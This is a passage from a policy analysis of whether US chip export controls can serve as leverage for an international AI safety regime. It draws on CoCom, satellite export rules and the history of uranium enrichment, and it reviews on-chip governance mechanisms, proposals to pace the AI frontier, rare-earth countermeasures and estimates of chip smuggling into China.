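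When a state uses a chokepoint to restrict exports, it can also ease the biggest problem of the target country's own suppliers, a lack of customers. According to the Stimson Center's *The “Chokepoint” Fallacy of Tech Export Controls* (2024), a Chinese state fund raised about $20 billion for the chip industry after 2014 and another $32 billion in 2019, with unimpressive results. Chinese electronics companies preferred foreign products, which were better and cheaper. The US controls of 2022 took away that choice and gave local suppliers a market. Some of the evidence for this is weak because it comes from Chinese investors and industry figures who benefit when others believe them. The mechanism is still plausible, whatever progress China has since made in lithography.

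### When a buyer should build its own

An example with invented numbers shows when it makes sense to stop relying on a dominant supplier. Suppose a country buys all its advanced chips from one foreign supplier, and a cut-off would cost it $400 billion. For $100 billion it could build an equally good substitute, and a cut-off would then cost it nothing. If the chance of a cut-off is *p*, the expected loss without a substitute is *p* × $400 billion, so building is worthwhile when *p* is above 25 percent.

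If the country puts the chance of a cut-off at 5 percent, its expected loss is 20, less than the 100 a substitute would cost, so it keeps buying. Suppose the supplier then threatens a cut-off, or cuts off somebody else, and the country raises its estimate to 30 percent. Its expected loss is now 120, so it builds the substitute. The supplier has lost its leverage over the country without withholding any chips from it. The country would previously have conceded anything worth up to 100 to avoid a certain cut-off, but with a substitute it no longer needs to concede anything. An apology would not restore the supplier's leverage, because even if the estimate fell back to 5 percent, the country would already have spent the 100 and have its substitute.

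The percentage covers the country's whole planning period. A 5 percent chance of a cut-off each year comes to about 26 percent over six years (1 − 0.95⁶), so a cautious government might build even if it thought a cut-off unlikely in any one year.

Changing the assumptions changes the decision:

| Situation | Cost of substitute | Chance of cut-off | Expected loss avoided | Build? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
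| Trusted supplier | 100 | 5% | 20 | No |
| After a threat | 100 | 30% | 120 | Yes |
| After a threat, with chipmaking equipment also restricted | 200 | 30% | 120 | No |
| After a threat, when the substitute has an even chance of failing | 100 | 30% | 60 | No |
| Four buyers sharing one substitute | 100 | 10% | 160 | Yes |

The row on chipmaking equipment has the best answer to the critics. A supplier that restricts equipment as well as chips doubles the price of independence and raises the break-even point to 50 percent. But if the restriction alarms the buyer enough to raise its estimate to 60 percent, the expected loss is 240, and the buyer builds anyway at twice the price. Much of the dispute over export controls is about whether they raise the break-even point or the buyer's estimate more. The bottom row shows why a dominant supplier should worry about its buyers cooperating. None of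 the four would build alone to avoid an expected loss of 40, but their combined expected loss of 160 is enough to justify building together.

The model's biggest omission is the time needed to build a substitute. In the model, a buyer gets the substitute as soon as it pays, but ASML and its partners took decades to develop EUV machines. A long construction time makes the substitute less valuable, because a buyer that starts today is still exposed to a cut-off until construction ends. It can also be a reason to start early, because a buyer that waits for the cut-off bears the loss for the whole construction period. The model also assumes that money can buy skill, but a country may be unable to get the engineers and specialized suppliers it needs at any price.

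The calculation also leaves out the supplier's reaction. A supplier that sees a substitute being built can lower its prices to make the project look wasteful, or cut the buyer off before the work is finished. And governments build chip plants for jobs, prestige and weapons, which the calculation doesn't include.

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger model the same problem in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. In their model, a country can make itself safer by depending less on a dominant power, but when many countries do this without coordinating, they break up world trade and finance more than is good for them. They also find that the dominant power's leverage rises disproportionately as it approaches control of the whole supply of an input, so a modest second source can make a buyer considerably more secure.

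Their main application is financial services, which they estimate to be the basis of US economic power, so the result may not apply fully to chips. If it does, a supplier with nearly the whole market has much more to lose from a small competitor than the competitor's market share would suggest.

### CoCom: lists grow, goods leak, allies quarrel

The longest record of allies withholding technology from a rival comes from the Cold War. In 1949 the United States and its partners set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, or CoCom, to keep militarily useful technology from the Soviet bloc. It grew to 17 members, including Japan and most of NATO, which agreed on lists of banned goods but never signed a treaty. CoCom disbanded in 1994. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025, Texas National Security Review) draws lessons from CoCom for today's chip controls,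 finding that the lists of banned goods grow, some of those goods leak through, and allies quarrel.

The lists grew partly because armies and civilians use many of the same goods. CoCom's members wanted to ban military technology and leave other trade alone. But the Soviet units that invaded Afghanistan in 1979 had trucks from the Kama River plant, which used Western equipment, and members of Congress were furious. A 1976 report for the US Defense Department had already urged controls on manufacturing know-how as well as products. It argued for controlling even the wide commercial use of computers, because such use would improve Soviet "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology. American presidents also tightened controls to punish Soviet conduct, including the trial of a dissident.

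Lind and Mastanduno find the same pressures today. A former Biden administration official told them about fighting every day to stop other agencies from expanding the list of controlled technologies. A state that ran a safety regime alone would face the same temptation. A buyer who accepted inspections of large training runs could not rule out that the supplier would later add conditions about trade, human rights or a war elsewhere. Lind and Mastanduno quote Drezner's observation that control of a hub makes attempts at coercion more likely, though it does not guarantee their success. In the model above, the buyer's estimate of the chance of being cut off would then rise with the supplier's power, even before the supplier had made any threat.

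Goods leaked because the Soviet Union worked hard to get them. By the early 1980s about a thousand KGB officers worldwide were working to steal foreign technology, including a hundred at the embassy in Tokyo and about sixty at the consulate near Silicon Valley. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that Soviet intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. CoCom's members also weakened the controls themselves by seeking thousands of exceptions a year during the détente of the 1970s. In one case, the Nixon administration let an American firm sell machines for making precision ball bearings, which probably helped the Soviet Union improve its missile guidance.

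The best-known breach came to light in 1987. American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarines had propellers far more advanced than earlier Soviet ones, which made the submarines quieter and harder for NATO to track. Investigators traced the improvement to computer-controlled milling machines that Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned company, had sold in violation of CoCom's rules. Toshiba had refused earlier Soviet requests but reconsidered after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment, because it saw no point in losing business to competitors who ignored the rules. The French government's excuse was that its machines were only slightly above the limit and that CoCom did not work very well.

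The worst quarrel among allies followed Poland's declaration of martial law in December 1981. West European companies were helping build a pipeline for Soviet gas, and the Reagan administration extended its sanctions to foreign firms involved in the project. Margaret Thatcher complained that a friend had deeply wounded Britain, and the French foreign minister spoke of economic warfare. European governments told their companies to ignore the embargo and honor their contracts. Lind and Mastanduno report that the embargo left the Soviet Union virtually unaffected.

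### What the controls did to the Soviet Union

CoCom may still have been useful. Philip Hanson, who wrote what Lind and Mastanduno call the authoritative study of Soviet technology imports, concluded that the embargo probably delayed progress in Soviet military capabilities. Maurice Mountain, who had directed export controls at the Defense Department, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had helped give the United States a lead of about two to five years. Using documents from a Soviet defector, the Department later calculated that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s.

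An estimated American lead of two to five years in 1978 is hard to reconcile with one of ten to twelve years only a few years earlier. Both estimates came from officials of the department that was pressing for stricter controls. If the later calculation is even roughly right, though, it indirectly supports controls, because stolen and smuggled technology could shorten the American lead by six years only if the Soviet Union could not have made the same progress without it.

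The Soviet economy was probably a bigger obstacle than CoCom. Factory managers had production quotas to meet, and new technology disrupted production. At one chemical plant, managers made British exporters rewrite the instruction to open a valve so that it specified "using both hands, three times counterclockwise". Civilian firms and the military shared little of what they learned. Copying foreign products also kept Soviet chipmakers behind, because Western firms had moved on by the time a copy was ready.

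China differs from the Soviet Union in ways that mostly make controls harder to sustain. Its companies compete internationally and have used foreign technology to build leading industries, including solar panels and batteries. Trade with the Soviet bloc was at most a tenth of CoCom members' total trade, while China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. China can also retaliate by restricting minerals that chipmakers need. It poses no direct military threat to the Netherlands like the one the Soviet Union posed to Western Europe. The United States also now negotiates with each government separately, so Chinese companies can stockpile equipment after the United States announces controls and before an ally does.

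Lind and Mastanduno write persuasively about the strain of keeping technology from a rival for decades, but CoCom is an imperfect guide to a safety regime. The Soviet Union could not earn access by admitting inspectors, so its only options were stealing and copying. CoCom also lasted 45 years despite the quarrels. Lind and Mastanduno themselves say it worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had agreed on a narrow list and Washington generally deferred to its partners.

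### Satellites without American parts

A dominant supplier can also lose business without cutting off any customers. In 1999 the United States placed commercial satellites and their parts under its arms export rules, after American companies had given China technical help following failed launches. A foreign manufacturer that used even one controlled American part then needed US permission to export the whole satellite. European manufacturers responded by offering satellites without such parts. Lind and Mastanduno report that American firms' share of the world satellite market fell from 63 percent in 1998 to 41 percent in 2005, and attribute the fall to the restrictions.

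The timing is also consistent with other explanations. In the late 1990s American companies were building large fleets of satellites for the telephone networks Iridium and Globalstar, both of which later went bankrupt, so 1998 was an unusually strong year to measure from. The telecommunications crash of 2000 and 2001 then reduced orders. Manufacturers also sell few large satellites a year, so a handful of contracts can change market shares substantially.

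The European designs are better evidence than the market shares, because the obvious reason to advertise a satellite as free of controlled American parts is to avoid American licences. They also show how the cost of a substitute varies along a supply chain. If replacing a part costs 4 and losing access to it would cost 400, a buyer should replace it once the chance of losing access passes 1 percent. The foreign direct product rule depends on American technology inside foreign products, so companies would replace the easiest pieces first. Few satellite parts were as hard to replace as an EUV machine, so the satellite case is a poor guide to the most difficult steps in chipmaking.

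### How the United States lost its enrichment monopoly

Uranium enrichment is a closer parallel, because the United States tried to use a near-monopoly on it to enforce safety rules. Enrichment raises the share of the isotope U-235 in uranium from its natural 0.7 percent to the roughly 3 percent that most power reactors need. A plant that can do this can also enrich uranium further to make material for bombs. Under its Atoms for Peace policy, which President Eisenhower announced in 1953, the United States supplied nuclear materials and know-how to countries that promised to use them peacefully and accepted American inspection, but it kept enrichment technology secret. *A history of non-proliferation efforts*, from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, explains that the buyers' dependence on American enrichment was meant to be central to enforcing the controls.

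France did not want to depend on the United States. In 1954 it began talks with Britain about building an enrichment plant, but Britain ended them after the United States objected. France then proposed a joint plant with its European partners. The United States had far more enrichment capacity than its military needed, and its offer of cheap and plentiful enriched uranium discouraged that project. In 1960 France decided to build a plant alone, despite strong American opposition, and it used the plant's enriched uranium in the trigger of its first hydrogen bomb in 1968.

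Other Europeans later shared the cost. Britain, the Netherlands and West Germany combined their work on gas centrifuges, which enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, and founded Urenco in 1970. France led the creation of Eurodif in 1973, with partners that came to include Italy, Belgium, Spain and Iran. The Soviet Union broke the American monopoly on supply by contracting to enrich uranium for France. The United States offered to share its technology for a European plant only after Europe's own projects had made substantial progress. The Europeans were skeptical, and the offer came to nothing.

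The United States dominated the Western uranium enrichment market before the mid-1970s, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. The Christian Science Monitor's *Enriching uranium for nuclear fuel* reported that by January 1981 the United States had about two-thirds of world enrichment capacity, Urenco and Eurodif together had nearly one-third, and the Soviet Union had 7 percent. (These shares are approximate and add up to slightly more than 100 percent.) Industry sources expected the two European companies to meet as much as half of world demand by 1990. Three West German electricity companies had just moved a large contract from the US government to Urenco.

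Capacity figures made the American position look stronger than it was, because many of the machines were idle. According to *The Federal Uranium Enrichment Program* (Montange, 1986), the non-communist world could produce 41.5 million separative work units (the standard measure of enrichment services) in 1985 but needed about 22 million, and the US government owned around three-quarters of the surplus.

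Montange, a lawyer who had advised uranium suppliers, mostly blames American business decisions. In 1973 the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the enrichment plants, began requiring customers to sign firm contracts eight years before they needed fuel. It expected US nuclear capacity to reach 1.2 million megawatts by 2000. Utilities rushed to reserve supplies, and in 1974 the Commission stopped taking new long-term orders. It wanted private American companies to build the next plants, but foreign governments built them instead.

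The government's demand forecasts then turned out to be about ten times too high, and it had committed to paying more than a billion dollars for electricity it did not use. Its costs rose above European prices, and an unfavorable exchange rate made matters worse. On this account, customers left because American enrichment was inflexible and expensive, and they would have left even if the United States had never attached a political condition.

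The order of events suggests that both explanations are partly right. France had sought independent enrichment since the mid-1950s, and Urenco and Eurodif existed before the United States closed its order books in 1974. American business policy therefore cannot explain why Europeans wanted their own plants, but it helps explain why they found so many customers and why Eurodif went ahead with a very large plant in 1974. By contrast, the cheap uranium of the 1950s delayed a European plant for years. SIPRI concludes that the policy as a whole slowed the spread of enrichment but did not stop it.

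### Whether the nuclear rules survived the competition

Competition did weaken the rules at first. In 1975 West Germany agreed to sell Brazil eight reactors along with enrichment and reprocessing plants (reprocessing extracts plutonium from used fuel). France agreed to sell reprocessing plants to South Korea and Pakistan. According to SIPRI, the strictness of the conditions had become part of the competition for contracts. South Korea and Taiwan dropped their plans under American pressure because they relied on the United States for their defense, but Pakistan and Brazil refused. Urenco was also the source of a disastrous leak. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a metallurgist who worked for a Dutch subcontractor of the company, took centrifuge designs to Pakistan in the mid-1970s, and they became the basis of that country's enrichment program.

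Seven of the suppliers then met in London in 1975 to work out common rules, and the group soon grew to fifteen. The Soviet Union sided with the United States there, against France, West Germany and Japan. In 1976 the members adopted voluntary guidelines for nuclear exports. France and West Germany stopped making new deals to export reprocessing plants, though West Germany kept its contract with Brazil. France eventually stopped helping with the Pakistani plant. Urenco's plants came under European safeguards, which the IAEA verified.

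The nuclear regime survived the end of the American monopoly, though with serious damage, because the new suppliers accepted its rules and most of them were US allies. The Soviet Union's part is more encouraging for AI, since it was a rival superpower that saw its own interest in limiting the spread of the technology. China could in principle play a similar role as a second supplier of AI chips. However, the Soviet Union had already helped China build the enrichment plant that produced material for China's first bomb, and China has had no comparable bad experience with exporting AI chips.

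The uranium enrichment market kept shifting long after the London talks. The American enrichment company, by then separate from the government, closed its obsolete plants and went bankrupt. Breakthrough Journal's *Don't Leave Uranium Enrichment to the Private Sector (and Russia)* puts the Russian state company's share of the world market at about 40 percent. A state that designs a regime around its own dominance may later be subject to that regime as a customer.

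A review of the nuclear fuel industry, which 46 countries attended between 1978 and 1980, recommended a middle course between monopoly and free proliferation. Its working group on enrichment wanted few plants, because every plant was a risk. It also wanted a competitive market open to developing countries, so that they would have less need to build their own plants. The same reasoning could apply to chips. A buyer with three independent suppliers can more easily withstand a quarrel with one of them, so it has less reason to build a substitute. If the three had agreed to stop supplying anyone who broke the safety rules, the buyer would still lose all three suppliers by breaking them. Such an agreement is hard to keep, because one supplier can win an order by ignoring it, as Toshiba did under CoCom.

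## The case that the effect depends on how and when the control is used

Some analysts think the optimists and the critics could both be right, depending on how the United States uses its position. They treat concentration as an asset that loses value over time. A government could trade it for safety commitments, trade it for something unrelated, or hold on to it until rivals catch up.

### Control, diffusion and leverage

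Sam Winter-Levy's December 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment draws on dozens of interviews with companies, academics and officials in the United States, the Gulf and India. It sorts opinion on American AI exports into three strategies, called control, diffusion and leverage. Winter-Levy calls these groupings crude, since a person might want strict rules for chips and none for software.

Under a strategy of control, the United States keeps advanced chips, large clusters and the best trained models inside a small club of allies, such as Britain, Japan, the Netherlands and South Korea. Members get secure access and would presumably have to apply the same restrictions. India, Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates would stay outside. The club chooses members by political alignment, whereas under Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement an outsider could qualify by passing inspections.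 The safety argument for the club is that a race between two countries already tempts both to cut corners, and a third or fourth competitor would leave less time for testing.

The supplier keeps its position under this strategy only as long as outsiders can't buy elsewhere. In 2024 China could not make enough leading-edge chips for itself and was unlikely to export many. But excluded buyers were already looking for alternatives. Saudi Arabia, which faced limits on buying American chips, was setting up joint ventures with Alibaba and SenseTime and had invested $400 million in Zhipu AI, a Chinese developer.

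Supporters of diffusion want to sell as many chips, data centers and models as possible, as soon as possible, and ask for little beyond payment. The supplier gets customers who would find it expensive to switch, and keeps revenue that might otherwise finance a competitor. Supporters mostly expect AI to spread over decades, as electricity did, so they see little value in a short head start. People who favor control tend to expect sudden breakthroughs within a few years, which would make even a brief delay for rivals worth a lot.

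Diffusion would put chips in many countries without conditions, so the supplier would have to ask for inspections after delivery if it later wanted a safety regime. It could threaten to withhold the next generation of chips, but that would alarm the customers it had worked to win.

Leverage, the strategy closest to the treaty designs, has the supplier approve exports country by country in return for commitments. Lennart Heim of RAND and Cullen O'Keefe of the Institute for Law & AI have proposed using export licences to spread safety and security rules. A buyer might have to report AI incidents, protect trained models from theft, check the identity of data center customers and keep a registry of chips. In exchange, it would get hardware that it could not get under a strategy of control.

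The United States loses bargaining power in these deals as Chinese production grows, which is a reason to make them early. But negotiating them takes time. Microsoft complained about the wait for licences to ship components for its partnership with G42, an Emirati technology company. G42 had by then reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment. According to Emirati sources, the Chinese government cited the delay as proof that the United States was an unreliable partner. An industry source also warned Winter-Levy that if the United States allocated a set number of chips to each country, it would create a "trustometer", a public ranking of how much it trusted each one.

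A supplier can ask chip buyers for many things besides safety. O'Keefe wants conditions limited to preventing global catastrophes from the most advanced AI, but officials might prefer military bases, votes at the United Nations, better trade terms or a peace agreement between Israel and Saudi Arabia. These requests compete with safety conditions, because a buyer that has already made a diplomatic concession to get chips will not expect to admit inspectors as well. Separate deals on different subjects also do not create common rules. Leverage therefore helps a global regime only if the supplier asks most buyers for roughly the same safety commitments and does not use that leverage for other demands.

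### What Washington did after 2024

US policy has since included parts of all three strategies. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued a framework that capped exports of computing power to most countries, which combined control with some leverage. The Trump administration rescinded it, promoted exports of American AI systems as a package, and let Nvidia and AMD sell some chips to China in return for a share of the revenue. In a March 2026 report for the Institute for Progress, Winter-Levy recommended how to run the government's AI export program. In July, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead* (Seth, 2026) described a turn back toward restriction.

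The US government used its leverage to ask for a share of revenue and got no safety commitment from China. Winter-Levy had expected something like this from an administration that liked deals and distrusted talk of AI safety.

The rescinded caps may still have had a lasting effect. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, judged that the framework had sent other nations "a clear signal" that the United States was willing and able to control their access to compute. If buyers took that seriously, the US government faced some of the drawbacks of making a threat without using it to obtain anything.

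### The closing window for rules built into chips

The case for acting early rests partly on how much engineering remains to be done. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verifying or enforcing rules through hardware on a scale from deployable now to speculative. Inspections, electricity monitoring and export controls are ready, but most of the mechanisms a treaty would especially need are still at the research stage. These include meters inside chips that count operations, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model, and off-switches tied to an operating licence.

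Governments can require such features most easily while chipmaking remains concentrated. Ansari sees three trends eroding that advantage: chipmaking is spreading, developers are learning to train across scattered sites, and a given capability needs less compute each year. Ansari estimates that the advantage will end around 2032 in a pessimistic scenario and 2036 in an optimistic one.

Ansari takes the engineering schedule from earlier work by Aarne and colleagues, who estimated that on-chip mechanisms would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become widespread. If chipmakers began at the start of 2027, the mechanisms would be widespread between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. The early end of that range matches the pessimistic date, and even the late end falls before the optimistic one. A two-year delay would move the range to between mid-2034 and the start of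 2037, so a slow project could miss both dates.

The closing dates are much less certain than the arithmetic, because they come from scenarios rather than a model of how fast Chinese fabs will improve. The window is also likely to close gradually. If a Chinese company began exporting good chips in 2033, most of the chips in the world's data centers would still be from the old suppliers, and any meters in them would keep working. But the new company's chips would have no meters unless China had agreed to require them. Acting early can cover the chips already in use by then and give China a working standard to adopt, but it cannot bind future producers, much as American control of enrichment in the 1950s could not bind Urenco.

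Haste could also produce a system that is hard to transfer to international control. In one off-switch design that Ansari describes, the manufacturer permanently wires a public key into each chip. The chip uses this key to check its operating licences, which only the holder of the matching private key can issue. The simplest version to build has one key holder, probably the US government or a company under its authority. Transferring that power to an international body later would require either trusting the first holder not to have kept a copy of the private key or replacing the chips.

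Ansari expects other states to reject any design that gives one state the power to enforce the rules, however good the engineering. Importing countries already worry about American dominance, and even the IAEA has no power to shut down a member's reactors remotely. One alternative is to require approval from a majority of a chosen group of governments, but nobody has worked out details such as who would belong to the group and what would happen if a member failed to respond.

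Identity checks on cloud customers, shared security specifications and a registry with common serial numbers carry much less of this risk, because they do not let anyone turn off a foreign data center and states can later hand the records to a joint institution. Ansari recommends starting on these now. The window is therefore a good reason to work quickly on records and prototypes, but not to deploy off-switches before several governments have agreed who will control them.

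### Using a lead to slow down

A large lead in compute might also improve safety by letting American companies spend time on testing without being overtaken. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is the best-known advocate of combining this idea with strict chip controls. He told ChinaTalk that fearing a race and supporting export controls "aren't really opposed", because he worried about the United States and China being equally matched. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said the most significant controllable factor in whether China closed the gap was its access to advanced chips and the tools to make them.

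In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued in September that taking an extra year or two to reach critical levels of AI capability could greatly reduce the danger, if developers used the time for safety research. He wanted American companies to slow down without giving up their country's lead. He also asked the US government to stop sales of powerful AI chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and to act against smuggling and remote access to data centers. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), he believed these steps would "widen America's lead significantly over the next 3-5 years".

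Amodei's follow-up essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), again calls for both coordination with China on AI safety and "holding the line on export controls". He rejects a pause as infeasible and undesirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build the most powerful AI first. He instead proposes a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger model to improve the next one. As Mowshowitz (2026) summarizes the passage on China in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Amodei thinks the American advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions, and he supports the MATCH, AI OVERWATCH and Chip Security bills.

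Suppose, using invented numbers, that the leader is 12 months ahead, measured in months of progress at the normal pace, and that precautions reduce its progress to 9 months' worth each year. How long the lead lasts then depends on the rival's pace. Chip controls can slow the rival, while copying the leader's models can speed it up.

| Leader's policy | Leader's progress per year | Rival's progress per year | Time until the lead is gone |
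|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions | 9 months | 12 months | 4 years |
| Precautions, with chip controls that work | 9 months | 9 months | Never |
| Precautions, with a rival that copies | 9 months | 15 months | 2 years |
| Full pause | 0 | 12 months | 1 year |
| Full pause, with chip controls that work | 0 | 9 months | 16 months |

Controls could support a mild slowdown indefinitely, but they add only four months to a full pause. So how much time safety research needs matters more than whether the controls work perfectly.

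Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that many years are needed, far longer than the American lead over China, so an international agreement is probably necessary. A model from the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group where Lifland works, predicts that waiting periods of 60 to 90 days for every improvement from January 2027 would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Lifland would reverse Amodei's order. The United States would first pause to gain time and show China that it was serious, then negotiate, and try to slow China down only if the talks failed.

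A lead in chips may also be less useful than it looks. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China about 4.6 million, without adjusting for how powerful each chip is. It argued that these totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips to equip one leading developer, and that China probably could for the largest training runs of the time. It predicted that concentrating chips in this way would stop working later, when a single model might need millions of them. Copying also makes a chip lead less useful. Seth reports that in July 2026 Anthropic said Chinese rivals were rapidly closing the gap by distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a better one.

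The leader would also have to know how far ahead it was. CSIS suggests that China might conceal major advances for one or two years. If the lead were 12 months but the estimate could be off by 12 months, a cautious government could hardly use any of it to slow down. Inspections in China would reduce that uncertainty, so even a slowdown that relies on an American lead would benefit from Chinese cooperation.

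### Why a restricted rival might refuse

China's commerce ministry called Amodei's September essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI", according to *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026). Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, objected that Amodei wanted China to cooperate while trying to hold it back. These remarks appeared in the state newspaper Global Times and would probably have been hostile to any American plan that mentioned export controls.

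*How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (Zhang, 2026) translates a less official complaint, a personal blog post by Liu Shengyu, a researcher at the Chinese developer DeepSeek. Liu disliked the race and expected AI to take over the work he loved. He kept going because he thought other companies would build the same models anyway, and he particularly did not want Anthropic to control the most advanced AI. An agreement that locked in the American lead would give people with his views the outcome they most want to avoid.

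Part of the objection is that if the United States keeps its export controls whatever China agrees to, it cannot offer the renewed access to chips that Belfield's plan included. It can still offer to slow its own developers, which should be worth something to a government that fears losing control of AI or falling further behind. A rival that expects to lose the race might even want that deal more than an equal would. But it would have to believe that the leader would slow down and that the deal would not end its own chance to catch up. Export controls could still support a bargain if the United States said in advance which ones it would lift and what China would have to do in return.

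### Rare earths and leverage in both directions

China can apply pressure of its own through rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets and other components, including parts of chipmaking machines. China does most of the world's rare earth refining. On October 9, 2025, its commerce ministry announced licensing rules that resembled the American foreign direct product rule. From December 1, a foreign company would have needed Chinese permission to export certain goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1 percent of their value. The ministry planned to review applications connected with advanced chips case by case.

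The announcement came ten days after the US government extended its export blacklist to companies at least half owned by firms already on it. President Trump threatened an additional 100 percent tariff. At the end of October, after Trump met Xi Jinping in South Korea, China suspended the October rules for a year and the United States did the same with its new ownership rule. China kept the narrower rare-earth licensing it had introduced in April, and the main American chip controls stayed in place.

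Two-way leverage evidently helped produce a truce, because both governments had something to lose and could offer similar concessions. It might also reduce the incentive to build a substitute. In the earlier example, the buyer spent $100 billion on a substitute once it thought a cut-off was 30 percent likely. If the seller's dependence on the buyer reduced that chance to 10 percent, the expected loss would be $40 billion, less than the cost of the substitute, and the buyer would keep buying.

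The October dispute probably raised those estimates on both sides, though. Each government had seen the other prepare a cut-off, and the one-year suspension gave both time to look for other suppliers. The truce also restored only part of the earlier position, and neither side accepted inspections or limits on its AI developers.

Mutual dependence makes a safety regime in which one side polices the other less credible, and one that both sides run together somewhat more attractive. The United States would find it harder to punish a Chinese violation by withholding chips, since China could respond by withholding magnets from American industry. How long that balance lasts depends on how quickly each side can replace what the other supplies. Other countries already know how to refine rare earths and left much of the business to China because of cost and pollution, so China's supply may be easier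 to replace than ASML's.

### The facts in dispute

Optimists, critics and those who stress timing disagree less about goals than about these questions:

- How many chips reach buyers whom the controls are meant to exclude? Conditional supply loses much of its force if the answer is many.
- Can inspectors or the chips themselves show where hardware is and what it is doing, without giving one government a switch over everyone else's data centers?
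- Would China have built its own supply chain just as quickly without the controls? If so, American restraint would preserve little leverage, and the best time to bargain is now. If the controls are speeding it up, each new restriction uses up some of the advantage that a regime would need.
- Will the United States accept inspections and limits at home, and keep its demands on buyers narrow and steady across changes of government?
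- For how long will dangerous AI require large numbers of advanced chips? A regime that takes eight years to build is worth much less if the systems it is meant to prevent can by then run on hardware that nobody tracks.

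## How much smuggling gets past the export controls

Nobody knows how many AI chips smugglers have taken into China, but the best estimates run to several hundred thousand. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner 2026) cites an estimate of more than 450,000 for 2024 and 2025 together, as much computing power as one or two of the leading AI supercomputers of early 2026. A regime that withholds chips from states that break its rules would have to prevent much more smuggling than the current export controls do.

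Tavenner does not name the source of the estimate, and two published figures fit it. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 466,000 smuggled chips for 2024 and 2025 combined. Adding CNAS's estimate for 2024 to ChinaTalk's for 2025 gives 452,000, but those are H100-equivalents. The units matter because smugglers moved to more powerful chips. By Epoch AI's numbers, the average smuggled chip had slightly less computing power than an H100 in 2024 and about 1.7 times as much in 2025, when roughly half were Nvidia's newer Blackwell models. Epoch AI's median for the two years is 660,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

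### From detected cases to a total

CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) made the first of these estimates, a median of 140,000 chips smuggled in 2024, within a range of 10,000 to several hundred thousand. CNAS modeled the two routes it thought most likely. In one, shell companies buy small batches from resellers in third countries and send them on. In the other, a working cloud company abroad acts as a front, buying in bulk and passing on some of the chips. To get the range, CNAS ran the calculation many times, with random values for uncertain quantities such as the number of front companies. As a rough check, it searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The listings implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s, though CNAS calls these data patchy and probably unreliable.

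Epoch AI estimates the total from both ends of the trade. To estimate how many chips leave legal channels, it added up the public allegations from 2024 and 2025, which came to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Two cases account for about nine tenths of that. The prosecution of people linked to the server maker Super Micro accounts for 141,000, and allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, account for 111,000. Megaspeed imported about 50,000 more Nvidia chips than Nvidia later found at its sites.

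Epoch AI then lowers the count, because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, and raises it to account for undetected smuggling. A simplified calculation counts three quarters of the Super Micro chips, half of the missing Megaspeed chips and all the others, which makes about 190,000. Epoch AI treats the allegations as roughly 80 percent accurate, leaving 153,000. It also assumes that investigators and reporters have found about a quarter of all smuggling, which would put the total at about 610,000. The full simulation gives a median of 530,000.

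Most of the uncertainty comes from the detection rate. The simplified sum gives 190,000 at a rate of 80 percent and 1.5 million at 10 percent, which spans almost all of Epoch AI's range for this method, 180,000 to 1.6 million. Epoch AI has no direct evidence for the rate, so it uses research on tax evasion, where authorities detect about 25 percent, and corporate fraud, where they detect about 33 percent. It expects a higher rate than for some other illicit trades because catching a repeat offender also exposes earlier deals. This reasoning is sensible, but nobody can check it until more smuggling rings are discovered.

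Epoch AI estimates how many chips arrive in China by multiplying the number of sellers there by the average number of chips each one sells. Newspapers reported between 70 and 100 sellers in 2024. If 75 sellers each sold an average of 2,000 chips a year, they would sell 150,000. Epoch AI thinks about 82 percent of smuggled chips pass through such sellers, so the total would be 183,000, close to its median estimate of 169,000 for 2024. Over both years, this method gives a median of 700,000 H100-equivalents. The final estimate combines this method with the one based on smuggling allegations, which gets more weight because court cases include specific quantities.

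The two results agree fairly well, but they are less independent than they look because some of the same deals appear on both lists. Part of Epoch AI's market model also came from CNAS, and ChinaTalk's figure started from the CNAS figure for 2024.

Customs records are a better check because they don't depend on leaks or prosecutions. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling controlled chips is legal inside China, which may be why importers there declared shipments that Malaysian exporters did not. At the prices in the Super Micro case, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 180,000 H100-equivalents, a plausible amount for one route among several. Trade statistics also disagree for reasons other than smuggling, such as goods passing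 through a third port, so the gap is at most suggestive of smuggling.

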